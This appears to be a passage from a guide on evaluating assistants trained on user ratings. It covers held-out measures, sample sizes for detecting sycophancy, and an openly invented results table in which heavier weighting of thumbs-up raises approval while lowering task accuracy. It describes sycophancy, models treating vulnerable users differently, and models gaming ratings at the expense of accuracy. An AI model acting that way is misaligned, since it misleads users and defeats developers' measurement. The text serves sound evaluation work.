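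Before the first training run, the developer chooses an outcome to measure that users don't rate and training never rewards. For a coding assistant, this could be whether the code passes tests the model hasn't seen, and for a booking assistant, whether the right booking appears in the database. An assistant that gives advice needs at least two measures: how often it accepts a false claim and how often it disputes a true one. Some test prompts should describe users who are distressed or easily influenced, because a model may treat them differently from other users.

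The tests have to be large enough to detect a harmful change. For example, a developer needs about 2,200 test conversations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophantic answers from 5% to 7%, at the usual 5% significance level.

Here are invented results for an assistant at two of the weights, with ratings from live users and 40,000 separate tasks with known answers:

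| Share of user data | Thumbs-up at weight 0.1 | Tasks solved at weight 0.1 | Thumbs-up at weight 0.3 | Tasks solved at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 25% | 62.0% | 72.0% | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| 50% | 63.0% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| 100% | 63.6% | 73.2% | 69.0% | 68.5% |

Ratings rise with every addition of data and are highest with all the data at a weight of 0.3, but that version solves fewer tasks than the one trained without user feedback. At a weight of 0.1, the first half of the data adds three points to the share of tasks solved. The second half adds only 0.2 points, much less than the 0.6 or so that chance alone could produce. The developer should choose a weight of 0.1 and stop at half the data, unless the rest costs almost nothing to use.

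Copies of the model saved during training help explain the decline at a weight of 0.3. If an early copy of the version with all the data solves 73% of tasks and later copies solve fewer, the developer can stop training sooner or tighten the KL limit. If even the early copies do worse than the version without user data, users probably prefer something that makes the answers less accurate. In that case, the developer should have independent raters judge some of the same pairs before collecting more ratings.
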